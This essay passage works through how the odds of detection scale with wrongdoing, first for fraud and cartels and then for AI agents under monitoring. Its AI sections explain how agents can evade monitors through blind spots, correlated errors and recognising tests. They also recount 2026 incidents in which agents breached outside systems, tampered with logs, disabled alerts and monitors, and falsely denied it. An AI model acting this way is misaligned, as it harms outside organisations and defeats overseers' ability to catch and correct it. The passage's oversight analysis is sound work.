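These cases are famous because the thefts were so large and lasted so long. Prosecutors believed Crundwell's was the largest theft of public funds in Illinois history, and the memorandum on Sachdeva cites reports that hers was the largest embezzlement uncovered in the United States in 2009. A comptroller who tried to grow a theft in the same way but lost the job after eight months would not have become famous.

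The simple model shows how much this selection matters. Suppose Crundwell had a 1% chance of being discovered in 1991. If β is 0, her chance of discovery stays at 1% a year, and she has an 81% chance of staying hidden for 21 years. If β is 1, every $181,000 she takes adds the same risk. She took about 297 times that amount in total, so her chance of staying hidden is exp(−2.97), or 5%.

Even with only a 5% chance each, about fifty of a thousand thieves who tried the same thing would succeed, and those fifty would be the ones people wrote case studies about. Crundwell's years undetected are therefore compatible with a risk of discovery that rises in proportion to the scale of the theft.

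Walters is harder to explain that way. If her chance of being caught was 1% in 1989, when she took only $32,000, the same calculation puts her odds of staying hidden at about one in four million. So if her starting risk was near 1%, either β was well below 1 or *a* fell over time. A fall in *a* is quite likely, given her promotion, her friend at the bank and her grateful colleagues. We can't separate the two explanations using her career alone, because she gained power and stole more at the same time.

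Chance alone may even explain how long these frauds lasted. ACFE's figures for owners and executives imply about a 3% chance of discovery each month. If 10,000 thieves each faced that same risk every month, about 125 would still be hidden after twelve years, roughly as long as Sachdeva lasted, and about five after twenty-one.

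## How much is never found, and how does that change the estimates?

Almost every scheme described so far eventually came to light. A bookkeeper who stole for three years, moved to another job and never came under suspicion would not appear in the data. Researchers can study only the schemes that were discovered, and those may differ from the rest. This problem is called detected-case bias.

ACFE's median duration of 12 months covers only workplace frauds that somebody discovered, so it doesn't show how likely discovery was. Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers steal from their employers in each of two countries, and employers catch 900 of them in one country and 100 in the other, in both cases after a year on average. A survey of discovered frauds would give the same duration for both countries.

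### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

To estimate how much wrongdoing is never found, researchers need a period when people suddenly look much harder for it than usual. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to avoid taking on another client like Enron. Journalists and short sellers also searched the same companies for scandals.

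Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, and D the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny exposes. Among companies with other auditors, the share with exposed frauds is D × F. If former Andersen clients committed fraud just as often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, the share among them is F. Dividing D × F by F gives D. For example, if 2% of companies with other auditors and 6% of former Andersen clients had exposed frauds, D would be one-third.

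| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally found |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 0.52 |

The best estimate combines the first two rows, because new auditors are better placed to spot false accounts than, say, secret price-fixing. It is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. On that basis about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. ("Fraud" is a loose term here, since the lawsuits ended in settlements and some restatements were probably honest mistakes.)

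Dyck and colleagues call 0.33 an upper bound on the share of frauds normally found, because the extra scrutiny surely missed some. For example, in about a quarter of cases, the Andersen partner in charge of the audit moved to the new firm and kept the client. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the share normally found drops to 0.26. They also cite an estimate of 0.06 from a statistical model of manipulated accounts, which uses a broader definition of misconduct.

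The answer could move the other way if Andersen's clients were more fraudulent than other auditors' clients, which the estimate assumes they were not. If they had committed 50% more fraud, D would be 0.50. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that they were worse on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, including scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed fraud in 2004–06, after the special attention had faded.

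These checks are fairly reassuring, though past exposures can't rule out that Andersen was a laxer auditor whose clients had more undiscovered fraud. Some estimates are also fragile. Leaving out communications and transport companies doubles the figure for auditor-exposed fraud to 0.59, while the figure for restatements barely changes.

### From 7% a month to 2%

In ACFE's survey, 33% of the discovered frauds surfaced within six months, which gave a monthly hazard of 6.5%. If employers discover only a third of all workplace frauds, then 11% of all frauds surface within six months, and the monthly hazard is 1.9%.

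This is an illustration, because the two studies cover different kinds of fraud. Dyck and colleagues studied misconduct at large listed companies, while ACFE's cases include many thefts and bribes at organisations of every size. Nobody knows what share of such thefts and bribes is ever discovered.

The later hazard of discovery depends on whether thieves who are never caught carry on indefinitely or stop on their own after about as long as the caught ones lasted.

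| Age of the fraud | Discovered frauds only | A third found, the rest never stop | A third found, the rest stop at similar ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Months 7–12 | 6.8% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Third year | 4.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

If the uncaught thieves never stop, they soon make up most of those still stealing, and by the third year the monthly chance of discovery is close to zero. If they do stop, the monthly chance is about a third of the survey's figure, however long the theft has lasted.

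The Andersen figures give a similar hazard by another route. A third of the hidden frauds came to light within 25 months, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 1.6% a month, though some of the others might have surfaced later. Dyck and colleagues doubt this. If the scrutiny had only brought discoveries forward, former Andersen clients should have had unusually few newly exposed frauds in 2004–06, and they did not.

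For the bookkeeper deciding whether to steal more, the hidden share matters only if it varies with the size of the scheme. If two-thirds of small schemes and two-thirds of large ones escape, the parameter *a* falls and β stays the same. Dyck and colleagues' results for smaller companies are mixed. Ordinary scrutiny exposed an estimated 42% of misstated accounts at smaller companies and 34% at large ones. For frauds that lead to shareholder lawsuits, the estimates were 29% at smaller companies and 47% at large ones, which may be because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. Company size is also an imperfect measure of fraud size, since a small company can have a large fraud.

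### What cartel durations measure

Competition economists have worked on the same problem because it affects how large the fines should be for cartels, which are groups of competitors who secretly agree on prices or share out customers. Under the standard theory, a fine deters a cartel only if it is at least the illegal profit divided by the chance of detection. If that chance is 20%, the fine must be at least five times the profit.

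Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. They inferred this from how long the discovered conspiracies had lasted. If the chance of discovery stays constant over time, cartels that last six years on average are discovered at a rate of about one in six per year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, used the same approach for the European Union and got 12.9–13.3%.

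But cartels also collapse when members undercut one another or the market changes. Harrington and Wei show that if every cartel faces the same constant chances of collapse and discovery, discovered cartels last the same average time as the rest. We can therefore use their durations to estimate only the combined rate of collapse and discovery, which was about 17% a year for 224 US cartels, and discovery could account for nearly all of that or hardly any.

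Many researchers, including Harrington in an earlier paper, have missed this distinction and taken 15% as the yearly chance of being caught. Citing these studies, a group of economists and professors told a US appeals court in 2014 that more than two-thirds of conspiratorial activity goes undetected. That may well be true, but nobody can work it out from durations.

Peru shows how the method can mislead. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, used data on 44 cartels to estimate a 25% yearly chance of detection. Cartels punished under an older competition law, which exposed their members to criminal prosecution, had been much shorter-lived than those punished under the law that replaced it. The method therefore gives a yearly chance of detection of 61% under the old law and 17% under the new one. But the cartels under the old law could have been shorter-lived because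 fear of prison made firms give up sooner, and Galano and García Oré warn against treating the gap as proof of better enforcement.

The same confusion can hide the effect of scale. Suppose bookkeepers who steal $10,000 a month have a 1% monthly chance of being discovered, and those who steal $40,000 have a 4% chance, so β is 1. Each month another 4% of each group stop for their own reasons and are never discovered. The $10,000 frauds then end at about 5% a month and the $40,000 frauds at about 8%, so the discovered frauds last 20 months on average in the first group and 12.5 in the second.

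Estimating β from those durations would give 0.34. That estimate ignores the share of frauds discovered, which is 20% of the slower frauds and 50% of the faster ones. The low values of β suggested by workplace frauds and Ponzi schemes also came from durations, so they could be too low for this reason alone.

### Easy cases go first

The hazard may fall with age in ACFE's survey because careless thieves are caught early. Suppose 1,000 schemes start together, half of them easy to find and half hard. Even if every scheme becomes likelier to be found each year, the overall hazard can fall, because the easy ones are found first and the hard ones make up more of what remains.

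| Year | Chance for an easy scheme | Chance for a hard scheme | Easy schemes still hidden at the start | Hard schemes still hidden at the start | Chance for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 500 | 500 | 35% |
| 2 | 70% | 12% | 200 | 450 | 30% |
| 3 | 80% | 14% | 60 | 396 | 23% |
| 4 | 90% | 16% | 12 | 341 | 19% |

Each scheme's own chance of discovery rises by half or more, but the group's chance falls by nearly half because almost all the schemes still hidden by the fourth year are hard to find.

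The mixture also distorts the record of discovered schemes. After four years, easy schemes make up 70% of those that investigators have found but almost none of the 287 still hidden. A researcher who studied concealment using only the discovered schemes would therefore learn mostly about schemes that were poorly concealed.

Galano and García Oré tested whether the hazard for Peru's cartels changes as they age. They fitted a curve whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls. They estimated the parameter at 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 1.03, so the hazard may fall with age but could also be constant.

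Such a fall might occur because some cartels are easier to detect than others. Galano and García Oré split the cartels by how hard the authority had judged them to detect, and found yearly rates of about 26% for the easy ones and 14% for the others. That gap alone would make the combined hazard decline a little. However, the authority made these judgements after catching the cartels, and based them partly on whether a member had come forward, so they are a poor guide to how hard the cartels were to find beforehand.

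Cartels differ in how likely they are to be discovered and how likely they are to collapse, but these differences have only a modest effect on estimates of average duration. Harrington and Wei explain that investigators catch more of the cartels that are easy to find, which makes cartels look shorter-lived than they are, while unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, which makes cartels look longer-lived. They estimate that the average for discovered cartels is between 15% too low and 10% too high as a measure of all cartels. We can therefore know quite well how long cartels last while having little idea how many are never found.

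### Counting offenders like fish

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed using a method called capture–recapture. They might net 100 fish from a lake, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish they catch have marks, about a fifth of the lake's fish are probably marked, which makes the total about 500.

In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) applied a more elaborate version to 492 firms that the European Commission had caught in cartels, 94 of them more than once. The model's two main unknowns are p, the chance that the Commission catches a firm in a given year, and a second probability, called r here, that a firm is still catchable the following year, meaning it hasn't closed, given up cartels for good or learned to avoid capture altogether.

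Suppose the Commission catches a firm in the first and third years but not in the second. The firm must have remained catchable throughout, so the Commission missed it in the second year. If p and r are constant, the chance of this sequence after the first capture is r(1 − p) × rp. Ormosi allowed p to change from year to year and looked for the values that best fitted all the firms' histories.

The estimated chance of capture was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%. This is close to Combe and colleagues' figure, but it is arguably a better measure of detection because the model estimates departures separately. It is still probably too high for cartels in general, since firms that the Commission has never caught are likely to be harder to catch. However, the model also counts a repeat offender as undetected if it behaved honestly for a year between offences,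 which lowers the estimate.

Getting caught also seems to change how firms behave. A firm had a 29% chance of remaining catchable in the year after the Commission caught it, compared with 88% in other years. Some firms presumably reformed and others hid better, but both look the same in the data.

The method could in principle be used to estimate β. Ormosi explains how to let p vary with a firm's characteristics, and one of these could be how much the cartel overcharges its customers each year. The estimate would apply only to offenders whom investigators had already caught once.

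### Why random audits come closest

In a random audit, auditors choose whom to examine by lottery, so a thief who takes a little is as likely to be examined as one who takes a lot, whether or not anyone suspects them. Tax authorities audit random samples of returns for this reason, and Brazil has audited local governments chosen by lottery.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes the Brazilian programme. Since 2003 a federal agency has drawn municipalities of up to 500,000 people in public lotteries, usually 60 at a time. It then chooses at random which federally funded projects to examine, such as a new school, and sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two. The auditors can't add other projects they find suspicious. By February 2015 they had visited 1,949 municipalities, and a random sample of their reports showed that officials had diverted 30%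 of the audited money.

That 30% includes money that nobody would otherwise have missed, so audits of this kind can show how many schemes exist, a figure missing from surveys of discovered fraud. Estimating β would also require knowing how many schemes of each size come to light without such audits.

Suppose an employer audits a random tenth of its offices and finds 120 thefts of about $10,000 a month and 30 of about $40,000. It then probably has around 1,200 small thefts and 300 large ones across all its offices. Suppose also that, over the next month, tips and routine checks expose 1% of the small thefts and 3% of the large ones in the offices it did not audit. The large thefts are four times the size and have three times the hazard, so β is about 0.8. Thieves who quit without being caught no longer distort the estimate, because the audit counted them while they were still stealing.

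The audit must be equally good at finding thefts of every size. If the auditors had found every large theft but only half of the small ones, there would be 2,400 small thefts, ordinary checks would be exposing only 0.5% of them a month, and β would be 1.3. A thief gains by stealing faster only if β is below 1, so this error would reverse the conclusion about whether to steal faster. The employer could test for the error by sending a second team to some of the same offices without telling them what the first had found.

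Avis and colleagues tested whether audits deter corruption and did not try to estimate β. They found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. An audit therefore changes the behaviour that later audits measure, though the first audit in each place avoids most of this problem.

Large-scale thieves may also be more senior or more careful than small-scale ones, and even a perfect audit would not remove that difference. The employer could compare people of the same rank in similar offices, but it can't observe how careful they are. An unbiased estimate of β would require setting the scale of the wrongdoing at random, which isn't feasible for real theft but is feasible for misconduct planted in tests of AI monitors.

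## How does evidence add up over many small acts by an AI agent?

Rita Crundwell forged 159 invoices over about two decades, while an AI agent can take hundreds of actions on a single task. A check that would rarely catch any one of those actions might therefore still expose the agent within days. This depends on how independent the chances of catching each action are, and on whether anybody follows up the warnings.

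### A small chance, many times over

Suppose a check has the same chance p of catching each unauthorised act, whatever happened with the earlier ones. The chance that it misses n acts in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, the check has a 50% chance of catching at least one act after about 700 acts, and a 95% chance after about 3,000. An agent that commits 100 such acts a day would reach 3,000 in a month. If p is 1%, the numbers fall to about 70 and 300 acts. The first catch comes after 1/p acts on average, regardless of how fast the agent works, which means β is 1 in the simple model.

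When some acts are riskier than others, the chance of missing them all is the product of the separate chances of missing each. For example, if 990 of 1,000 acts carry a 0.01% risk of detection each and the other ten carry a 10% risk each, the overall chance of detection is 68%. Without the ten risky acts, it is only 9%. An agent that can recognize and avoid risky acts may therefore stay hidden much longer than you would expect from its level of activity.

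### A blind spot puts a ceiling on detection

The formula assumes that each act gives the check an independent chance to catch it. That wasn't true of Sachdeva's false entries at Koss, because she and her accountant could alter the reconciliation meant to catch them. The assumption can also fail for an AI monitor. If the monitor never receives the logs from one system, it will miss everything an agent does there.

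Suppose there is a 20% chance that a blind spot covers everything a particular agent does. The chance of detection after n acts is then 0.8 × (1 − (1 − p)^n), which never exceeds 80%.

| Unauthorised acts | p = 0.1%, no blind spot | p = 0.1%, 20% chance of a blind spot | p = 1%, 20% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% | 51% |
| 700 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 76% | 80% |
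| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 80% |

Making the monitor ten times as sensitive greatly improves detection over the first few hundred acts but makes no difference by 10,000 acts. At that point, halving the chance of a blind spot would raise detection from 80% to 90%. The blind spot therefore matters more than p for an agent that acts thousands of times.

The longer the acts go undetected, the more likely it is that a blind spot covers them. If p is 0.1% and the monitor has missed 3,000 acts, the probability of a blind spot has risen from 20% to 83%, and the chance of catching the next act has fallen from 0.08% to under 0.02%. Workplace theft may show the same pattern, since careful thieves make up a growing share of those not yet caught.

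### Do extra monitors help?

A second monitor with an unrelated 20% chance of a blind spot would raise the ceiling from 80% to 96%. If it had the same blind spot as the first, the ceiling would stay at 80%. Nuclear engineers worry about backup equipment for this reason. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for nuclear plants treat common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components, as important contributors to risk.

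AI models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been about 0.3% if the models had chosen independently. Some of the applicants with no interviews were presumably unsuitable, so some of the shared rejections may have been correct.

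More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it could lead to correlated failures of oversight.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked out how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. Their main panel used five small models with two styles of prompt each, making ten judges, which had to choose the better of two answers. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges are worth

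n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five.

Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker models raised that to 3.8, because strong and weak models tended to fail on different questions. However, the three leading models alone gave the most accurate majority votes, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. These judges were comparing answers, and models that look for misconduct might share more or fewer errors.

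### Fifty real cases among ten thousand alerts

When a monitor raises an alert, someone still has to judge whether it is genuine. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions a month, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, producing 10,000 false alerts. If the monitor also flags 50 sessions with real misconduct, only about one alert in 200 is genuine.

Reviewers who can read 2,000 alerts a month, picked at random, will see about ten of the 50, or one in five. If the monitor flags half of all sessions with misconduct, and reviewers recognise half of the genuine alerts they read, a session with misconduct has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, chance of leading to discovery. An agent that misbehaves in one session a month therefore faces a monthly hazard of 5%.

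Now suppose the company makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it flags 90% of the misconduct but also 1% of the innocent sessions. Reviewers face about 100,000 alerts and can read only 2% of them. The chance of discovery falls to 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.9%, even though the monitor misses far less misconduct. Reviewers could avoid this by reading the most suspicious alerts first, provided the monitor ranks them well. Doubling the number of reviewers would double the chance of discovery at either setting. The SEC was similarly short of capacity when its staff decided Madoff's trading data would take too long to review.

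If one agent misbehaves in twice as many sessions, reviewers are about twice as likely to catch it in a given month, because its alerts barely change the total number of alerts. But if the company doubles its use of agents and misconduct doubles as well, the same reviewers still see about ten genuine alerts a month, so discoveries don't increase. AI reviewers could review more alerts, though they might miss the same misconduct the monitor misses.

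Counting alerts can reveal more than reading them one at a time. If 10,000 agents share the work equally, each produces about one false alert a month, so an agent with 50 alerts would stand out at once. Fifty agents with one genuine alert each would not. (An agent with an unusual but legitimate job might stand out too.)

### What a total can reveal

Auditors can also compare a total with its expected value, which may expose many small acts that each look normal. But totals vary even without wrongdoing. If transactions vary independently, the random variation in their total grows with the square root of their number.

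Suppose a company's agents place 10,000 orders a month, averaging $100 each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $50. The monthly total averages $1 million, with a standard deviation of $50 × √10,000, or $5,000. An auditor who queries any total more than two standard deviations above average will query about 2% of months without wrongdoing. If wrongdoing adds $10,000, or 1% of spending, to a month's total, the auditor will query it about half the time.

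With a million orders a month, the same calculation gives a detectable excess of $100,000, or 0.1% of spending. The number of orders has grown a hundredfold, but the detectable excess has grown only tenfold. As the business grows, an agent that diverts 1% of spending therefore becomes obvious to auditors, while one that takes a fixed $10,000 a month becomes much harder to notice.

Watching for longer also helps. At the smaller company, a monthly excess of $2,500 is too small to distinguish from normal variation in a single month. After 16 months it adds up to $40,000, while the standard deviation of the 16-month total is $20,000. But the auditor has to know what the total would be without wrongdoing, and Washington had no such figure for its property tax refunds.

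The square-root rule is also a best case because it assumes that orders vary independently, while a price rise or a busy season affects many orders at once. Correlation between orders multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, a factor that also appears in Hossain and colleagues' formula. With a correlation ρ of just 0.01, the detectable excess is about 10% of spending at both companies, and the extra orders no longer help.

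### What a clean sample rules out

If reviewers check 3,000 random sessions and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, because at that rate they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If n random samples contain no cases, the rate is below about 3/n, with the same confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It follows from the repeated-acts formula, since (1 − p)^n is about 5% when p is 3/n.

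A rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 10,000 sessions with misconduct among 10 million. The reviewers may also have missed some misconduct. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If reviewers recognise only half of the misconduct they see, the upper limit on its rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If they can't recognise a certain kind of misconduct at all, clean samples set no limit on how common that kind is.

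In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT's use of GPT-5.4 and found none. They assumed that their audit would reliably recognise a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000, a more cautious threshold than the 0.00043% given by the rule of three.

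### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

A model's answers vary, so a question that usually gets a safe reply might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such small probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in tests. They estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each test question and converted it to a score on a logarithmic scale. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity, and extended the line to a larger number of questions.

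Researchers used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000. For requests involving dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also used the repeated-acts formula with a different probability, p, for each question, and found that the overall risk could be high even when no single question was likely to produce harm. But they assumed that the test questions were typical of later ones, and their tests of misaligned actions used two-option questions instead of agents at work.

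The method did worse on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They also show that forecasts can fail badly when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in real use will include about a hundred.

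Other researchers sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and then correct for the change. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times more likely to come from the altered model than from the original, the original's rate is one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports measuring rates of about that size with 500 samples. The same number of samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful answers. Pernice and Aranguri used a related method on a small model in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

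Another way to estimate the chance of a rare event is to break it into a series of more common steps. An event with a one-in-1,000 chance might consist of three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate the chance that a model gives an extremely long or repetitive answer, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. They used artificial prompts, and caution that their figures do not measure how often such answers occur in real use.

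Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of misbehaviour with real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the cases of misbehaviour. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They think the error arose mainly because the simulation differed from the real system.

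These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves. How often a monitor catches it is a separate question.

### Stronger agents and stronger monitors

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gave AI agents a main task and a side task to hide from an AI monitor. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. METR measured each model's strength by its time horizon, roughly how long a task the model can complete, in human working time.

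Agents hid more side tasks when they were stronger or the monitor was weaker. When monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons helped predict how often agents succeeded. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the same monitor should therefore expect p to fall.

Monitors caught 52% of the successful side tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5 when they saw only its actions, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. Reading the reasoning helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because monitors saw only summaries of it, or because they already caught this agent very often.

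*Monitoring Monitorability* also reports that monitors do better when they have access to the agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions. Giving a weak monitor more computing time helped, especially when it could read the reasoning. In the experiments of *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, however, monitors with less information often outperformed monitors that saw everything.

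METR's catch rates are far higher than the 0.1% in the first example, but so is the rate of false alarms. Wrongly flagging 5% of 10 million sessions would produce 500,000 false alerts. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more misconduct.

If a monitor catches 80% of acts on average, its chance of catching an agent that repeats an act depends on whether its misses are independent. If it has an independent 80% chance each time, it will miss three acts in a row less than 1% of the time. If it always catches four kinds of act out of five and never catches the fifth, an agent can repeat the fifth kind indefinitely without being caught. METR's results suggest something in between, because the strongest monitors caught nearly all the obvious side tasks, and the runs they missed tended to be ones that METR thinks humans would also find hard to catch.

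### Measuring p with planted cases

METR's experiment is a planted test, the most direct way to measure p. The tester hides known cases of misconduct among ordinary sessions and counts how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 150 of 200 planted cases, p is about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 81%.

To measure the chance of discovery, the tester also has to let the alerts reach human reviewers who don't know which cases are planted. If the reviewers identify only ten of the 200, that chance is 5%, even if the monitor flagged them all. Planting several cases of each kind would help show whether the misses are scattered or come from a common blind spot. Varying the number of acts in each case would show how the odds of discovery grow with scale.

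The results apply only to misconduct that resembles the planted cases. Suppose the monitor catches 75% of those but only 5% of a kind the tester never thought of. If that kind makes up half of the real misconduct, the true catch rate is 40%. METR cautions that it had not tried to maximize the performance of its agents or monitors, and that only a small minority of runs involved interesting attempts at concealment. Its catch rates may therefore overstate how often monitors would catch an agent that is good at hiding its misconduct.

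AI models can also recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified 98.9–100% of the sessions from traditional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better. An agent's good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. An AI monitor might likewise recognise a planted case and treat it differently from a real one. Building the cases from real sessions should help, since GPT-5.2 labelled Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

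A company can compare the monitor's catch rate on planted tests with its catch rate on real misconduct that came to light in other ways, such as through customer complaints. If the monitor had flagged only 10 of 40 such cases, a 75% catch rate on planted ones would look much too optimistic. The comparison would still leave out misconduct that neither the monitor nor the customers noticed.

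## How have AI agents' hidden misdeeds come to light so far?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than twenty cases in which their AI agents acted without authorisation, often on other organisations' computers. Most of the cases arose in training or testing, where models may run without the safeguards customers get. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October, OpenAI's list had 19 cases.

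The table covers twelve incidents with at least some known dates, all in 2026. The times in brackets run from when the activity started to when the developer discovered it. A blank cell means no answer is public.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Agents | Outside systems | First to notice | Signs of concealment | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 July | 19 July (10 days) | About 1,200 | At least 2 companies | Hugging Face | Tried to tamper with logs | About 8 weeks |
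| OpenAI: German wiki | Mid-May | | | 1 wiki | Wiki moderators, in June | Tried to hide from moderators | |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | 1 | 1 portal | | | |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September (2–3 months) | 1 | 1 wallet | OpenAI | | |
| OpenAI: alerts switched off | 3 October | By 20 October | 1 | | OpenAI | Unclear | |
| OpenAI: monitor removed | 6 October | By 20 October | 1 | | OpenAI | False denial | |
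| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August (7 months) | 1 | More than 1 | Anthropic | None found | |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 24 July | 4, working separately | 1 company | Anthropic | None found | Same day |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 24 July | 1 | 15 | Anthropic | None found | Same day |
| Anthropic: research model | April or later | 24 July | 1 | 1 company | Anthropic | None found | Same day |
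| UK government test of Claude Mythos 5 | July | By 4 August | | 1 software project | UK testers | Fake accounts | |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | July | About 2 months later | 1 | 1 website | | | |

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to agents that OpenAI was training and testing. OpenAI meant most of them to work separately, without internet access. On 12 May one agent left a note on a shared internal system, and others began using that system as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet.

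An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the later security problem did not learn of its significance. OpenAI's longer technical report describes another chance on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the alert to agents using the message board and advised that the test could continue.

The agents then became so active that the shared system crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

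Hugging Face's timeline, which Dubach summarises, begins early on 9 July. The agents entered the company's main systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. An alert triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network finally prompted OpenAI to act on 19 July.

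METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. According to SentiSense's *OpenAI publishes a 37-page report on the AI agents*, they exchanged roughly 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the breach itself.

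As in Madoff's case, the growth of the wrongdoing produced evidence, since one agent's notes alone would not have crashed the system. But staff treated the crash as a security fault to repair and did not begin stopping the tests for another 15 days.

The number of actions also shows that repeated wrongdoing is little more likely to be discovered when no check covers it. The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions. If OpenAI had had an independent 0.1% chance of catching each one, the odds of missing them all would have been about one in 45 million. A blind spot common to the actions is far more plausible, and OpenAI acknowledges that these tests lacked the level of safeguards it applies to its released products.

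### A quiet wiki and its moderators

Some of the same summer's activity was public. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents posted to DseWiki, a little-used German-language site about coding. SiliconANGLE puts the total at about 17,000 posts, on a wiki that had seen some 20 edits in the previous decade, so there was almost no other activity to hide them among.

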